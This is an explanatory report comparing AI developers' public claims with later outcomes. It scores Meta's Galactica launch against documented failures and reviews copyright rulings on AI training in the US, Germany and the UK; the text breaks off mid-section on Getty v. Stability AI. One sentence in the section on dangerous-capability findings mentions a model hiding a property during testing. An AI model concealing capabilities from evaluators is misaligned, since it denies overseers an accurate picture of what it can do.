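# How AI developers' public legal and safety claims compare with later outcomes

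## Which claims can be checked, and against what

AI developers, the companies that train and release artificial intelligence models, have told courts that copying books to train a model is lawful, customers that a new release is safe, and governments how they will behave. Many of these public statements can now be compared with court rulings, accidents, retractions, tests by outsiders and the companies' own later reports. The comparison matters because regulators and forecasters often have little evidence beyond what developers tell them. It requires care because many of the developers' statements could never turn out false, and many later events settle less than they seem to.

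### Where the claims come from

A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, uses a very large set of numbers, called weights, to predict what comes next in a text. Training adjusts the weights through what The Conversation's *The Galactica AI model was trained on scientific knowledge* calls a word-guessing game, repeated many times on text that the developer has gathered from websites, books and papers. The resulting base model continues text fluently but does not reliably answer questions or refuse harmful ones, so most developers train it further to do both. They can then release the model by opening a website, selling access to other companies, or publishing the weights for anyone to download. Unlike a website, which the developer can close within hours, weights cannot be recalled once people have downloaded them.

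Lawsuits force developers to discuss training, so claims about data and copying appear in court filings and sworn testimony. Safety claims appear mostly in company posts and in system cards, the reports on tests and risks that developers publish with a model. Executives make further claims in interviews and on social media, usually with less checking by lawyers. System cards follow no common pattern. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) compares documents from five leading developers. xAI's document for Grok 4.1 concentrates on refusals and resistance to attack, while Meta's for Llama 4 emphasises environmental footprint and safeguards. Across 100 model cards, technical topics appeared more than 90% of the time and safety-critical ones often less than half. A developer that writes less leaves less to check, so a long list of failed claims may partly reflect how many claims the developer made.

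### Claims, puffery and six kinds of claim

A claim is a public statement definite enough that a later event could show it right or wrong. Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) used nearly the same test in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, defining verifiable claims as falsifiable statements on which evidence and argument can bear. Their examples of typical developer claims range from a promise to follow stated rules on data use, which an auditor could check, to an uncheckable promise to act "in a way that aligns with society's interests". They complained that claims about AI development were often too vague to assess from public information. Several of them worked at OpenAI, so the complaint came partly from inside the industry.

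Lawyers call vague claims puffery, meaning praise so general that no reasonable person would rely on it. In 1892 the Carbolic Smoke Ball Company argued in the English Court of Appeal that its advertised offer to pay £100 if its influenza preventive failed was "mere puff". It lost, because naming a sum of money and a condition made the offer definite. The same test works on a launch announcement. If no event could make the speaker retract a statement, it is puffery, and this report gives no verdict on it.

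In *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models*, Moshood, Bolante and colleagues (2026) collected 178 candidate sentences on three safety topics from two system cards, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. They kept sentences that assert a concrete result or behaviour, or describe how the developer trained the model, and dropped those that only describe a test or advise users. That left 56 claims, 29 of which outsiders could test by prompting the model. Most of the others concerned internal workings or test procedures that an outsider cannot repeat. They also dropped every statement about the future, which is reasonable for a test that can be run today, but promises and predictions are among the most consequential things developers say, and they can be checked against later events.

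Claims fall into six kinds, depending on who or what can settle them. A *legal opinion* is a claim about what the law allows, and courts settle it. An example is the claim that training on copyrighted books is fair use, the US doctrine that permits some copying without permission. A *statement of fact* is a claim about what is or was true, such as which data the developer used, whether the model can reproduce passages from it, or how well the model does on an exam. Documents and measurements settle these claims if outsiders can get access to the evidence. An *assurance* is a claim that a product, a safeguard or a fix is safe or works. One well-documented failure is enough to disprove an assurance worded in absolute terms.

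A *finding about dangerous capability* is a developer's conclusion that a model can, or cannot, do something like help a novice make a biological weapon. Many developers publish a safety framework, a policy that sets out which capabilities would trigger which safeguards, and a conclusion that a model lacks such a capability is a below-threshold finding. Testers can show that a model has a dangerous capability by observing it, but failing to observe it is much weaker evidence that the model lacks it. Seth and Sankarapu (2026) explain in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that a model that hides a property during testing leaves the same record as one that never had it. They call a claim "fragile" when outsiders cannot reproduce the check or when the evidence is of the wrong type to support it, though such a claim may still be true.

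A *commitment* is a promise about the developer's own future conduct, and many commitments are conditional. One in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) requires a developer to have a full set of dangerous-capability tests in place by the time it deploys models beyond the current frontier of coding ability. Until the developer deploys such a model, it has neither kept nor broken the promise. Someone also has to decide where the frontier lies. A *forecast* is a prediction about the world, such as what models will be able to do in two years. Without a date and a measure, a forecast can remain unresolved indefinitely.

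### Outcomes, verdicts and hard cases

An outcome is a later ruling, incident, retraction, independent test or measured result against which a claim can be checked. Each check yields one of four verdicts. A claim is *borne out* if the outcome matches what an ordinary reader would have taken the words to mean, and *contradicted* if the outcome is incompatible with that meaning. It is *partly borne out* if it holds for only some of the cases it covers, or to a lesser degree than the words suggest. Otherwise it is *unresolved*. Moshood and colleagues were similarly cautious when their tests found nothing against a claim, recording "no counterexample observed" rather than calling it verified. A verdict doesn't show whether the developer was honest, since developers can be sincerely wrong or right by luck. How far to believe a developer's next claim depends not only on past verdicts but also on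 how likely the developer would have been to say the same thing if it were false, and on how the cases were chosen.

Lawsuits produce the most misleading outcomes. When a developer settles, the case ends without a judge deciding the disputed law. A company may pay to avoid a ruinous trial that it would probably have won, and authors may accept less than they asked for because they fear losing. However large the settlement, it leaves the developer's legal claim unresolved, except on points the judge had already decided. A trial judge's ruling does not bind other trial judges, and an appeal court can reverse it, so any assessment that relies on one should give the ruling's date and the level of the court.

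It is fair to check a statement of fact against what was true when the developer made it. A developer who repeats the statement later is making a new claim. *Galactica* (Taylor, Kardas and colleagues, 2022), a paper on a language model for science that Meta built, reported a record 77.6% on a set of medical research questions, where the previous best was 72.2%. Later models have scored higher, but the claim was about the record in November 2022, so their scores don't make it false. A finding that a model is below the threshold for a dangerous capability was wrong from the start if users discover that the unaltered model had the capability all along. If the developer has since upgraded the model, the finding is only out of date.

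A warning can help prevent the harm it predicts, which makes it hard to check against later outcomes. The Decoder's *Danger to science* recounts that when Galactica appeared, the computer scientist Michael Black predicted an era of "deep scientific fakes", in which researchers would collect citations for papers they never wrote and others would copy those citations. Meta took the public demo down within days. The absence of a flood of fakes from Galactica is poor evidence against Black's prediction, because the alarm may have helped to stop it. Similarly, when a developer calls its own model dangerous and withholds it, the absence of harm is poor evidence that the warning was wrong. Testers can check whether the model does what the warning describes, but whether the wider harm would have followed remains unresolved.

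Claims are even harder to check when nothing has been disclosed, because a lack of reported incidents may mean that none occurred or only that nobody disclosed one. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scores companies on promises about safety and security, and gives no point for protecting model weights when the entry reads "No relevant evidence found". But a company might protect its weights well without publishing the details, so that score measures disclosure more than conduct, and "unresolved" would be a better verdict. When the promise was to publish something, a missing report comes close to being the breach. Scale AI, which tests other developers' models, lost the point for reporting safety evaluations because the reviewers found none for its own product, Donovan. Silence can also matter legally, since under its *Policy Statement on Deception*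 the US Federal Trade Commission can sometimes presume that an omission leaves buyers with false beliefs.

### One launch scored: Galactica

Meta opened the Galactica demo on 15 November 2022. The announcement listed five abilities: summarising academic literature, solving maths problems, generating Wiki articles, writing scientific code, and annotating molecules and proteins (quoted in VentureBeat's *What Meta learned from Galactica* (2023)). Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief scientist, went further on Twitter, writing that if a user typed in a text, Galactica "will generate a paper with relevant references, formulas, and everything" (*Bigshot chief scientist of major corporation can't handle criticism* (2022) reproduces the line from MIT Technology Review). On 17 November the team announced that it had "paused the demo for now". *Meta Halts Academic Paper Generator AI Demo After 3 Days* (2022)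 prints the full notice.

Each launch sentence quoted above needs to be checked separately against what the model did, because the withdrawal alone does not contradict the whole launch. The withdrawal notice included thanks to users but no admission of error, and none of the quoted sentences contained a promise that the demo was safe or would stay up.

Meta's own paper contained some of the best evidence. Taylor and colleagues reported that Galactica scored 20.4% on MATH, a set of competition problems, compared with 8.8% for Google's general model PaLM and 33.6% for a Google model specialised in mathematics. Its accuracy at naming the right paper for a citation ranged from 36.6% for references in running text to 69.1% for well-known concepts outside machine learning. On a measure that penalises both wrong and missing keywords, its keywords for proteins scored 54.5% for a held-out group of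 animals that includes elephants, but 21.9% for proteins with fewer close relatives in the training data. Taylor and colleagues also described the model as "significantly less biased and toxic than existing language models". On one test of stereotyping, where 50 is ideal, it scored 60.5, compared with 67.2 and 69.5 for two rivals, but it did worse than both on age.

Outsiders supplied the rest of the evidence. On launch day Davis (2022), in *Experiment with GALACTICA*, asked the model for two wiki articles. The first was supposed to be about measuring the gravitational constant, but it described a satellite test of general relativity and said that a mission flown in 1976 had been cancelled in 1966. The second defined a transit of Venus correctly but listed dozens of impossible dates. Xu, Ebner and colleagues (2022), in *Galactica*, a chat thread among users of the proof checker Lean, shared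 similar failures. One of them requested Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean and got a different, false statement: if an odd prime p divides aᵖ + bᵖ − cᵖ, then p divides a, b or c. A counterexample is p = 3, a = b = 1 and c = 2, where the sum is −6, which is divisible by 3, but none of a, b and c is. Vice's *Facebook pulls its new AI for science because it's broken and terrible* reported that other academics found real authors credited with papers that do not exist.

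| Words used at the launch or withdrawal | Kind of claim | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| "solve math problems" | statement of fact | partly borne out |
| "annotate molecules and proteins" | statement of fact | partly borne out |
| "generate Wiki articles" | statement of fact | contradicted, on few trials |
| "summarize academic literature" | statement of fact | unresolved |
| "write scientific code" | statement of fact | unresolved |
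| "will generate a paper with relevant references" | statement of fact | contradicted |
| "less biased and toxic than existing language models" | assurance | partly borne out |
| "the next interface for how humans access scientific knowledge" | forecast | unresolved |
| "Outputs may be unreliable!" | statement of fact | borne out |
| "Our models are available for researchers" | statement of fact | borne out |

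A few of these verdicts are debatable. Solving one competition problem in five is rated "partly", while a better rate on citations is rated "contradicted", because the claims were worded differently. The announcement listed things Galactica could do, and some successes support a claim of ability. LeCun told users what they would get, which requires more consistent results. Summaries and code stay unresolved because people tend to post amusing or alarming failures, so the posts don't show how often Galactica failed. Davis, by contrast, published both of the articles requested, including the good parts. The three "partly" verdicts rest on Meta's own figures, and the unflattering ones are easier to trust because Meta had no reason to understate its model's performance. The forecast had no date and concerned language models in general. ChatGPT came out two weeks after Galactica and had 100 million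 weekly users within a year, but few of them may have been using it for science.

People at Meta later disagreed about what Galactica was for. Joelle Pineau, Meta's vice-president of AI research, told VentureBeat in 2023 that using it to write papers was "not the intent" and that Meta had "probably misjudged" expectations. Yet when Meta released its next model that February, LeCun had described Galactica as "designed to help scientists write scientific papers". The paper's lead author, quoted in Willison (2023), admitted that an overstretched team of eight had released a base model "without checks" and relied on four disclaimers on the demo.

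Those disclaimers were accurate. AI Business' *Meta's Galactica AI Criticized as 'Dangerous' for Science* reports that every output carried a warning that language models are prone to "hallucinate", or produce fluent falsehoods. Meta's model card, *GALACTICA 120 B (huge)*, which still accompanies the downloadable weights, offers "no guarantees of truthful output" and cautions against using the model in products without safeguards. A warning beside a claim can narrow what readers take the claim to mean. Anyone who used the demo saw one, but LeCun's sentence carried no such warning and reached people who had not yet opened the demo.

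## Claims that training on copyrighted works is lawful in the United States

Copying a whole book or article without permission infringes US copyright unless an exception applies, and training a language model involves copying many of them. Developers claim that this copying is fair use, and authors, newspapers and music companies have filed dozens of lawsuits disputing that claim. Trial judges accepted the fair use defense in two cases about language models, but a trial judge and then an appeals court rejected it in a case about a legal search engine. The most closely watched case, against OpenAI, still awaits a ruling.

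### What the developers claimed

The New York Times sued OpenAI on 27 December 2023 for copying its articles to train ChatGPT. OpenAI posted a reply on 8 January 2024, declaring that "Training is fair use" and citing "long-standing and widely accepted precedents". At that time, no US court had decided whether any developer's training was fair use. OpenAI's later wording varies. In March 2025 its spokesman told NPR (2025) that the company builds its models from public data in a manner "grounded in fair use". OpenAI's running page about the case, *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*, repeats that phrase as fact near the top, but further down it says "We believe" that training and use qualify as fair use.

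Meta told a federal court in San Francisco in September 2023 that training its Llama models was "transformative by nature and quintessential fair use". A month later, Anthropic told the US Copyright Office that the copying done to train its Claude models was "merely an intermediate step" in extracting material that copyright does not protect. Ross Intelligence, a start-up that had trained a search engine for lawyers, told an appeal court in September 2025 that its use of copyrighted works was "spectacularly transformative", according to Bloomberg Law's *Ross Urges 3rd Cir. to Reverse First AI Training Fair Use Ruling* (2025). Six months later, it added that fair use in AI training was "paramount" to national security, as Bloomberg Law's *Ross Invokes Anthropic National Security Clash in Fair Use Case* (2026) reports.

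OpenAI's 2024 claim was about training in general, while Ross was defending its own conduct. A developer can be right that training is lawful and still have broken the law when it obtained the books, kept them, or showed them to users. For example, a court ruled for Anthropic on training, but the company then paid $1.5 billion to settle claims over how it had obtained its library.

### The four factors

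Fair use is a defence, so the developer has to prove it. The Copyright Act tells judges to weigh four factors but gives no formula for combining them. The first is the purpose and character of the use. It helps the copier if the use is *transformative*, meaning that it serves a new purpose instead of substituting for the original. A commercial purpose counts against the copier. The second factor is the nature of the work; novels, for example, get more protection than factual reports. The third is how much of the work the copier took. Training usually copies whole works, but judges also consider whether the copier needed that much and how much of it reached the public. The fourth is the effect on the market for the work.

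The argument over the first fair use factor centers on two precedents. In 2015 the federal appeals court in New York allowed Google to scan millions of books so that people could search them and see snippets. Developers see training as the same kind of copying. In 2023 the Supreme Court ruled against the Andy Warhol Foundation, which had licensed Warhol's portrait of Prince to a magazine without paying the photographer whose picture Warhol had used. The Court held that a new style or message was not enough to favor fair use under this factor when the new work served much the same commercial purpose as the old one. The Copyright Alliance (2026), a rights holders' group, argues that this decision undermines the older rulings that developers rely on.

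The fourth factor is even harder to apply, because training might hurt an author's market in at least three ways. The model might give readers the work itself or a close substitute. The author might lose a licence fee that the developer would otherwise have paid. Or the model might help people produce so many competing books and articles that the original sells less, even though none of them copies it, a harm lawyers call market dilution. The lost-fee argument risks being circular, because an author is owed a fee only if the developer needed permission, which is what the court has to decide.

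### Thomson Reuters v. Ross

Ross's search engine answered lawyers' questions with passages from court opinions, which nobody owns. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a legal database whose editors write headnotes, which are short summaries of the points of law in each opinion. The appeal court's opinion in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc* (Montgomery-Reeves, 2026) describes how Ross used the headnotes. A contractor wrote about 25,000 training memos for Ross, each with a legal question and four to six passages labeled on a scale from "great" to "irrelevant". The drafters turned thousands of headnotes into questions, and the "great" passage was most often the one Westlaw had linked to the headnote. The search engine learned from these pairs which passages answer which questions. It could show users only passages from opinions, not headnotes.

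Thomson Reuters sued Ross in 2020. In September 2023 Judge Stephanos Bibas, an appeals judge sitting in the Delaware trial court, mostly left the dispute to a jury. He wrote that the copying was transformative if the AI "only studied the language patterns in the headnotes" to learn how to produce quotations from judicial opinions, but not if Ross had used the headnotes to recreate Westlaw's creative drafting (reproduced in ChatGPT Is Eating the World, *Judge Bibas rejects fair use defense in AI training*, 2025).

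On 11 February 2025 Bibas reversed course and granted Thomson Reuters partial summary judgment, a decision without trial on points that no reasonable jury could decide the other way. He had compared each of 2,830 headnotes with the memo questions and the underlying opinions. For 2,243 of them, the question was so close to the headnote and so unlike the opinion that nobody could reasonably deny the copying. Ross won the second and third fair use factors, because headnotes are not very creative and users never saw them. Thomson Reuters won the first and fourth, which counted for more. Ross had taken the headnotes to build a competing research tool, and its copying also threatened a possible market in training data. It did not matter whether Thomson Reuters had trained its own search tools on the headnotes, because the effect on a "potential market for AI training data is enough" (Bibas, quoted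 in Ballard Spahr, 2025).

In *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)*, the law professor Matthew Sag (2025) was unconvinced by the court's ruling and found little explanation of why Ross's copying differed from copying that courts had allowed in earlier cases about a plagiarism checker, a digital library and Google Books. In all three cases, a computer processed whole works and the public saw little or none of the text.

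Ross appealed. In a brief described by Law360, it argued that it had used only about 25,000 of some 28 million headnotes, less than a tenth of one per cent. It also relied on an April 2026 decision in which the same appeal court sided with UpCodes, a website that republishes building standards written into law. But UpCodes had won largely because the standards body failed to prove it was losing business, according to Sterne Kessler's *Third Circuit Probes Fair Use in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*, and Thomson Reuters had better evidence of harm. At the hearing in June 2026, Ross admitted that the two products were to some extent the same from a user's point of view.

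On 29 September 2026 three judges of the Third Circuit, the federal appeal court in Philadelphia, upheld the ruling. Tamika Montgomery-Reeves, writing for all three, called it "no more than an ordinary copyright case". The judges found the headnotes original enough to protect because editors had to choose what each one covered and how to phrase it. Ross had advertised its product in competition with Westlaw at similar prices, its executives hoped customers would switch, and some law firms did. Ross's best argument was that it had only trained on the headnotes and never republished them. The judges accepted that training was an "intermediate step", the same description Anthropic had given the Copyright Office in 2023, but thought it changed little. They called the use "minimally transformative at best", as quoted in TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial*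 (2026).

It is less clear how far the decision applies to generative models, which write new text. It binds trial courts only in Pennsylvania, New Jersey, Delaware and the US Virgin Islands, and Montgomery-Reeves noted that Ross's system created no new expression. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that copyright lawyers nonetheless expect litigants to test its reasoning almost immediately. The part other courts are most likely to adopt is the judges' method, which looked beyond the training step to whether the finished product did the same job as the original. A newspaper could argue that a chatbot answering questions about the day's news does the newspaper's job. A developer would reply that its model also writes code and drafts letters, and that it learned from a vast range of text, while Ross used one rival's editorial work to build a competing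 product. The second difference seems more important, because a product with many uses can still replace a newspaper in one of them.

Some accounts overstate the ruling's scope. Mills (2026), in *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist*, writes that the court held that training is not fair use wherever a licensing market exists or is emerging. The court's own summary of its holding mentions only direct competition and a highly similar purpose. Madigan (2026), writing for the Copyright Alliance in *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, also reads the ruling broadly. Thomson Reuters had asked for a narrower ruling. Its lawyers wrote in a brief, quoted in Practice Source's *Thomson Reuters blasts appeal in dispute over Westlaw copying*, that "This is not a generative AI case", and they accepted that copying to train AI might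 sometimes be fair.

Critics of the ruling think the judges went wrong before they reached fair use. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026), from a group that favours broad access to written works, criticises how the court handled *merger*, the rule that copyright does not protect wording when there are very few ways to express an idea. There are only so many ways to state a point of law accurately in a sentence or two. Ross had complained that Judge Bibas would let Thomson Reuters own a sentence taken from a public judicial opinion just because an editor had isolated it. The objection has some force for headnotes that track an opinion closely, but the 2,243 headnotes in the case are those where the memo question resembled the headnote and not the opinion. If the critics are right about merger, the case would be a poor guide to fair use, because there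 would have been nothing to infringe.

### Bartz v. Anthropic

Three authors sued Anthropic in San Francisco in August 2024. The evidence showed that the company had downloaded more than seven million copies of books from pirate sites. It had also bought millions of printed books, cut off their bindings and scanned them. It kept the files in a central library and trained Claude on selections from them. (Where other developers got their data is a separate subject, as is how much of it their models can repeat.)

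Judge William Alsup ruled on these uses separately on 23 June 2025. He held that training was fair use, calling the technology "among the most transformative many of us will see in our lifetimes" and noting that the plaintiffs had not alleged that Claude gave users copies of their books. He rejected their concern about competing works, likening it to a complaint about "training schoolchildren to write well". Scanning the purchased books was also fair use, since Anthropic had only replaced a paper copy with a digital one. The pirated library was not fair use (Techdirt, *Judge Alsup*, 2025). Anthropic argued that the downloads served the same purpose as the training, but Alsup held that a later fair use does not excuse taking books that the company could have bought.

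Alsup ordered a trial over the pirated copies and later allowed the authors to sue on behalf of a class that eventually covered roughly 480,000 works. US law lets a jury award between $750 and $150,000 for each work infringed, with the highest awards reserved for wilful infringement, so damages could in theory have ranged from $360 million to $72 billion. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a work, and to destroy the pirated files. The deal covered past conduct and gave Anthropic no licence for future training. Mills dates the court's final approval to July 2026, but that article overstates the Third Circuit's ruling, so the date may be unreliable.

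The settlement is weak evidence about whether training is lawful, because Anthropic had already won on that question and faced trial only over the library. It also ended the case before an appeals court could review either part of Alsup's ruling, so the ruling remains the view of one trial judge.

### Kadrey v. Meta

Two days after Alsup ruled, Judge Vince Chhabria decided a similar case in the same courthouse. Thirteen authors had sued Meta for training Llama on their books, which Meta had also taken from pirate libraries. Chhabria ruled for Meta, but wrote that the decision did not mean Meta's training was lawful, only that "these plaintiffs made the wrong arguments" and had not gathered evidence for the right one.

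The authors argued that Llama could reproduce passages from their books and that Meta had deprived them of licence fees. Chhabria found that Llama reproduced too little to matter and rejected the fee argument as circular. Chhabria thought market dilution was a better argument. A model that can produce endless romance novels or celebrity biographies might shrink the market for human-written ones, although it probably threatens little-known writers more than famous ones. PayAuthors' *Kadrey v. Meta* (2026) explains that Meta's use was so transformative that the authors needed to win decisively on market harm, and they had offered no real evidence of dilution. Chhabria expected many other authors to win with better evidence. Chhabria also rejected the claim that paying for books would stop AI development, since companies expecting to earn billions would find a way to pay.

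The two judges also disagreed about piracy. Alsup treated the pirated library as a separate use from training and ruled that it was not fair use. Chhabria treated Meta's downloading as part of the training, so the purpose of the training counted in Meta's favour. He left for later a separate claim that Meta had shared pirated files with other people while downloading them.

The judges in the three cases accepted different kinds of market harm:

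| Kind of harm | *Ross*, trial court, February 2025 | *Bartz*, June 2025 | *Kadrey*, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The product replaces the original | accepted | authors alleged no copied output | not shown |
| Lost licence fees for training | accepted | rejected | rejected |
| A flood of competing works | not at issue | rejected | accepted in principle, no evidence |

### The Copyright Office and the US government

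A few weeks earlier, in May 2025, the Copyright Office, which registers copyrights and advises Congress, had concluded that some training would qualify as fair use and some would not, as EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* reports. Non-commercial research that reveals none of the original text would usually qualify. But a company that copies vast numbers of works to produce competing material for sale, especially if it got them illegally, "goes beyond established fair use boundaries". The Office also endorsed the dilution argument but acknowledged that no court had gone that far. The report does not bind judges, but it is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's unqualified 2024 claim, because the Office considers that fair use depends on what the developer copied, how it got the copies and what the model produces.

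The US government has since taken the developers' side. On 30 October 2026, OpenAI published excerpts from 20 court filings supporting fair use, including one from the government, according to Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026). Courts consider the government's views but don't have to adopt them. Ross had already cited a Justice Department statement to the Third Circuit, which Thomson Reuters said did not help Ross's defence (Law360, *Thomson Reuters Says DOJ AI Stance Doesn't Back Ross*), and Ross still lost.

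### In re OpenAI

In April 2025 about a dozen lawsuits against OpenAI and its partner Microsoft went to Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan, under the name *In re OpenAI*. The plaintiffs include the Times, other news publishers, and the Authors Guild. On 4 September 2026 OpenAI, Microsoft and five news organisations each asked Stein to decide central questions without a trial. PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case* observes that the two sides' accounts barely overlap. The publishers counted 10.8 million articles taken for training, while OpenAI counted 24 verbatim reproductions in 20 million chats, so both counts could be right.

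In its brief on the news cases, *Defendants' Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), OpenAI argues that it trained its models to learn patterns of language and facts about the world, whereas journalists write articles for people to read. It also argues that news is highly factual, which helps its case on the second fair use factor. On market harm, an economist hired by OpenAI compared individual users' browsing before and after they took up ChatGPT and found no effect on their visits to the publishers' sites. OpenAI says the publishers' experts criticised the study without producing a measurement of their own, and that the Times has record numbers of subscribers.

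The economist's study is better evidence than the subscriber numbers, because the Times might have grown even faster without ChatGPT. Neither addresses lost licence fees, an issue on which developers may fare worse in New York than in California. In 1994 the appeal court whose rulings bind Stein decided that Texaco's scientists could not freely photocopy journal articles, partly because publishers had a workable way to license copies. The Copyright Alliance argues that a healthy market in training licences now exists too. OpenAI's page lists partnerships with more than 20 publications. In a brief to Stein, *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag*, Sag (2026) replies that licences which buy access or avoid a lawsuit do not prove a wider market, and that licensing at the scale of the internet is impossible. The outcome could depend largely on which account of those deals Stein accepts.

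OpenAI relies on the two California rulings, quoting Alsup's phrase "most transformative" and Chhabria's statement that there was "no serious question" about the first factor. It does not mention Chhabria's view that such training will often be illegal. Its news brief also does not cite Bibas's ruling in *Ross*, issued 19 months earlier, though a companion brief on books contains the fuller legal argument. The Third Circuit's decision came 25 days after OpenAI filed.

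OpenAI could win on training and still be liable on other claims. In the news brief, it also defends Browse, a feature that fetches web pages and answers questions from them, as fair use and says that publishers implicitly allowed it. Rijo reports that the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia and filed in support of neither side, thinks that training the models was probably fair use but that fetching pages and reproducing them in answers probably is not. The Copyright Alliance and Sag also disagree about how much it should matter where OpenAI got its books. The Copyright Alliance wants knowing use of pirated copies to weigh heavily against fair use. Sag would count the source of the copies only as part of the market factor, which is closer to Chhabria's approach than to Alsup's.

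On 6 November 2026, Stein accepted 56 amicus briefs, which are arguments from people or groups who are not parties to the case. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) lists publishers, actors' and writers' unions and the economist Joseph Stiglitz on one side, and library associations, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and technology trade groups on the other. Harfield (2026), writing for the Copyright Alliance, said that most of the first 52 briefs backed the rights holders. OpenAI's post includes 20 excerpts, one of them from Sag, who formally supported neither party, and mentions no brief for the publishers. Judges do not decide cases by the number of briefs on each side, so neither tally helps to predict the result. As of late November 2026, OpenAI's timeline of the case listed no ruling on fair use.

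### How both sides' claims fared

Rights holders have also made confident claims that should be compared with later outcomes. The authors who sued Anthropic accused it of building its business by "stealing hundreds of thousands of copyrighted books". A lawyer for the newspapers told NPR in March 2025 that OpenAI and Microsoft were "profiting wildly from stealing" the newspapers' content. While Ross's appeal was pending, Thomson Reuters said that Westlaw's editorial content "cannot be used without our consent".

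| Claim | Speaker | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| "Training is fair use" | OpenAI, January 2024 | unresolved |
| Two judges found training "protected by fair use" in their cases, confirming what the law had long supported | OpenAI, litigation page | partly borne out |
| Copying to train Claude is lawful intermediate copying | Anthropic, October 2023 | borne out, by one trial judge |
| Downloading pirated books for a library was fair because it served training | Anthropic, 2025 | contradicted, by one trial judge |
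| Training Llama is "quintessential fair use" | Meta, September 2023 | partly borne out, by one trial judge |
| Ross's use was "spectacularly transformative" | Ross, September 2025 | contradicted, on appeal |
| Anthropic built its business by "stealing" books | authors, August 2024 | partly borne out |
| Meta infringed copyright by training on thirteen authors' books | the authors, 2023 | contradicted, by one trial judge |
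| Westlaw content "cannot be used without our consent" | Thomson Reuters, 2025 | partly borne out |
| OpenAI and Microsoft profit from "stealing" news | publishers' lawyer, March 2025 | unresolved |

Meta won its case, but its claim is rated only "partly" correct because it called its training "quintessential" fair use, meaning a textbook example, and the judge who ruled for it thought that much similar training would be illegal. *Ross* does not contradict OpenAI's 2024 claim. That claim was about publicly available internet material, and Ross copied from a subscription database to build a search engine. But OpenAI wrote as if the law were settled, and three trial judges have since disagreed with one another about which harms count. The writers who sued Anthropic were right about the downloads, and if anything understated the number, but they lost on training. Thomson Reuters won on 2,243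 headnotes against one competitor, which does not establish a general right to refuse the use of copyrighted work for training.

The newspapers' case has narrowed but continues. IPWatchdog's *New York Judge Keeps Key Aspects of Suit Against OpenAI Alive* (2025) reports that in April 2025 Stein let the main infringement claims proceed but dismissed claims of unfair competition and, in one of the suits, a claim that ChatGPT's summaries were unlawful abridgments. OpenAI lists further dismissals in August 2026. It also says that the plaintiffs withdrew a key study that October, after OpenAI showed that their lawyers had paid for the research without disclosing it. None of these setbacks for the publishers decides whether OpenAI needed permission to train on the articles.

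## Legal claims in Europe and outside copyright law

European copyright law has no general fair use defence, so a developer there needs a specific exception. The most important is for *text and data mining*, the automated analysis of large collections. EU law allows anyone to copy works for this purpose if they have lawful access and the owner has not reserved the right. American judges have mostly accepted the training of language models but objected to how developers got the books. European courts have focused more on what a finished model contains and shows to users than on training. Developers' claims about privacy, defamation and free speech have also reached court, often without a ruling on the main point.

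### GEMA v. OpenAI

GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters and composers in Germany, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known German songs. GEMA said that GPT-4 and GPT-4o had stored the lyrics and that ChatGPT reproduced large parts of them in response to simple questions. According to Chambers' *The historic ruling of the Regional Court in Munich*, OpenAI argued that its models do not store specific texts and only reflect statistical patterns learned in training. It also argued that users, who type the requests, are responsible for the answers.

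The Regional Court of Munich I rejected both arguments on 11 November 2025. According to RTTNews' *German court rules against OpenAI for using song lyrics without license*, the court reasoned that the lyrics were too long and complex for the models to have produced them by coincidence, so the models had to contain them in some form. EU law gives copyright owners control over reproduction "by any means and in any form", and the judges saw no reason to exempt text held as numerical weights. The court therefore found one copy inside the model and another in each answer that displayed the lyrics. It held OpenAI responsible for the answers because the users' requests had been simple.

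OpenAI also relied on the text and data mining exception. Meese (2025), in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI*, explains that the court applied the exception to copies made to assemble the training data but not to training the model, since analysing a song does not require keeping it.

The court upheld GEMA's claims for an injunction, information and damages, according to Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025). Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)* reports that the injunction forbids OpenAI to reproduce the lyrics or store them on infrastructure in Germany. GEMA lost one claim, that ChatGPT had violated songwriters' personality rights by sometimes crediting them with garbled versions of their lyrics. The court did not think this harmed the songwriters seriously enough to violate those rights.

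OpenAI said in a statement printed in JUVE Patent's *Open AI must pay GEMA licence fee for ChatGPT* that the decision covered only "a limited set of lyrics". The order is limited to those lyrics, but the reasoning would apply to any protected text that a model can reproduce on request. OpenAI appealed in early December 2025, according to the Swiss law firm MME (2026), and Hogan Lovells lists the case as pending before the Higher Regional Court in Munich.

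### Getty Images v. Stability AI

A week before the Munich ruling, the High Court in London decided a case about Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images from text. Getty Images, which licenses photographs, accused the model's developer, Stability AI, of training it on Getty's images without permission. Getty had dropped most of its case by the end of the trial. According to Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd (High Court)*, Getty accepted that there was no evidence that the training took place in the United Kingdom. It also dropped its copyright claim about the model's output.

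Getty's remaining copyright claim was for *secondary infringement*, which covers people who import or deal in an article that they know, or have reason to believe, is an "infringing copy". The rule was written for things like pirated records. Getty argued that Stable Diffusion's weights were an infringing copy because making them in Britain would have infringed its copyright. Stability replied that an article must be a physical object, and that the weights were not a copy of anything.

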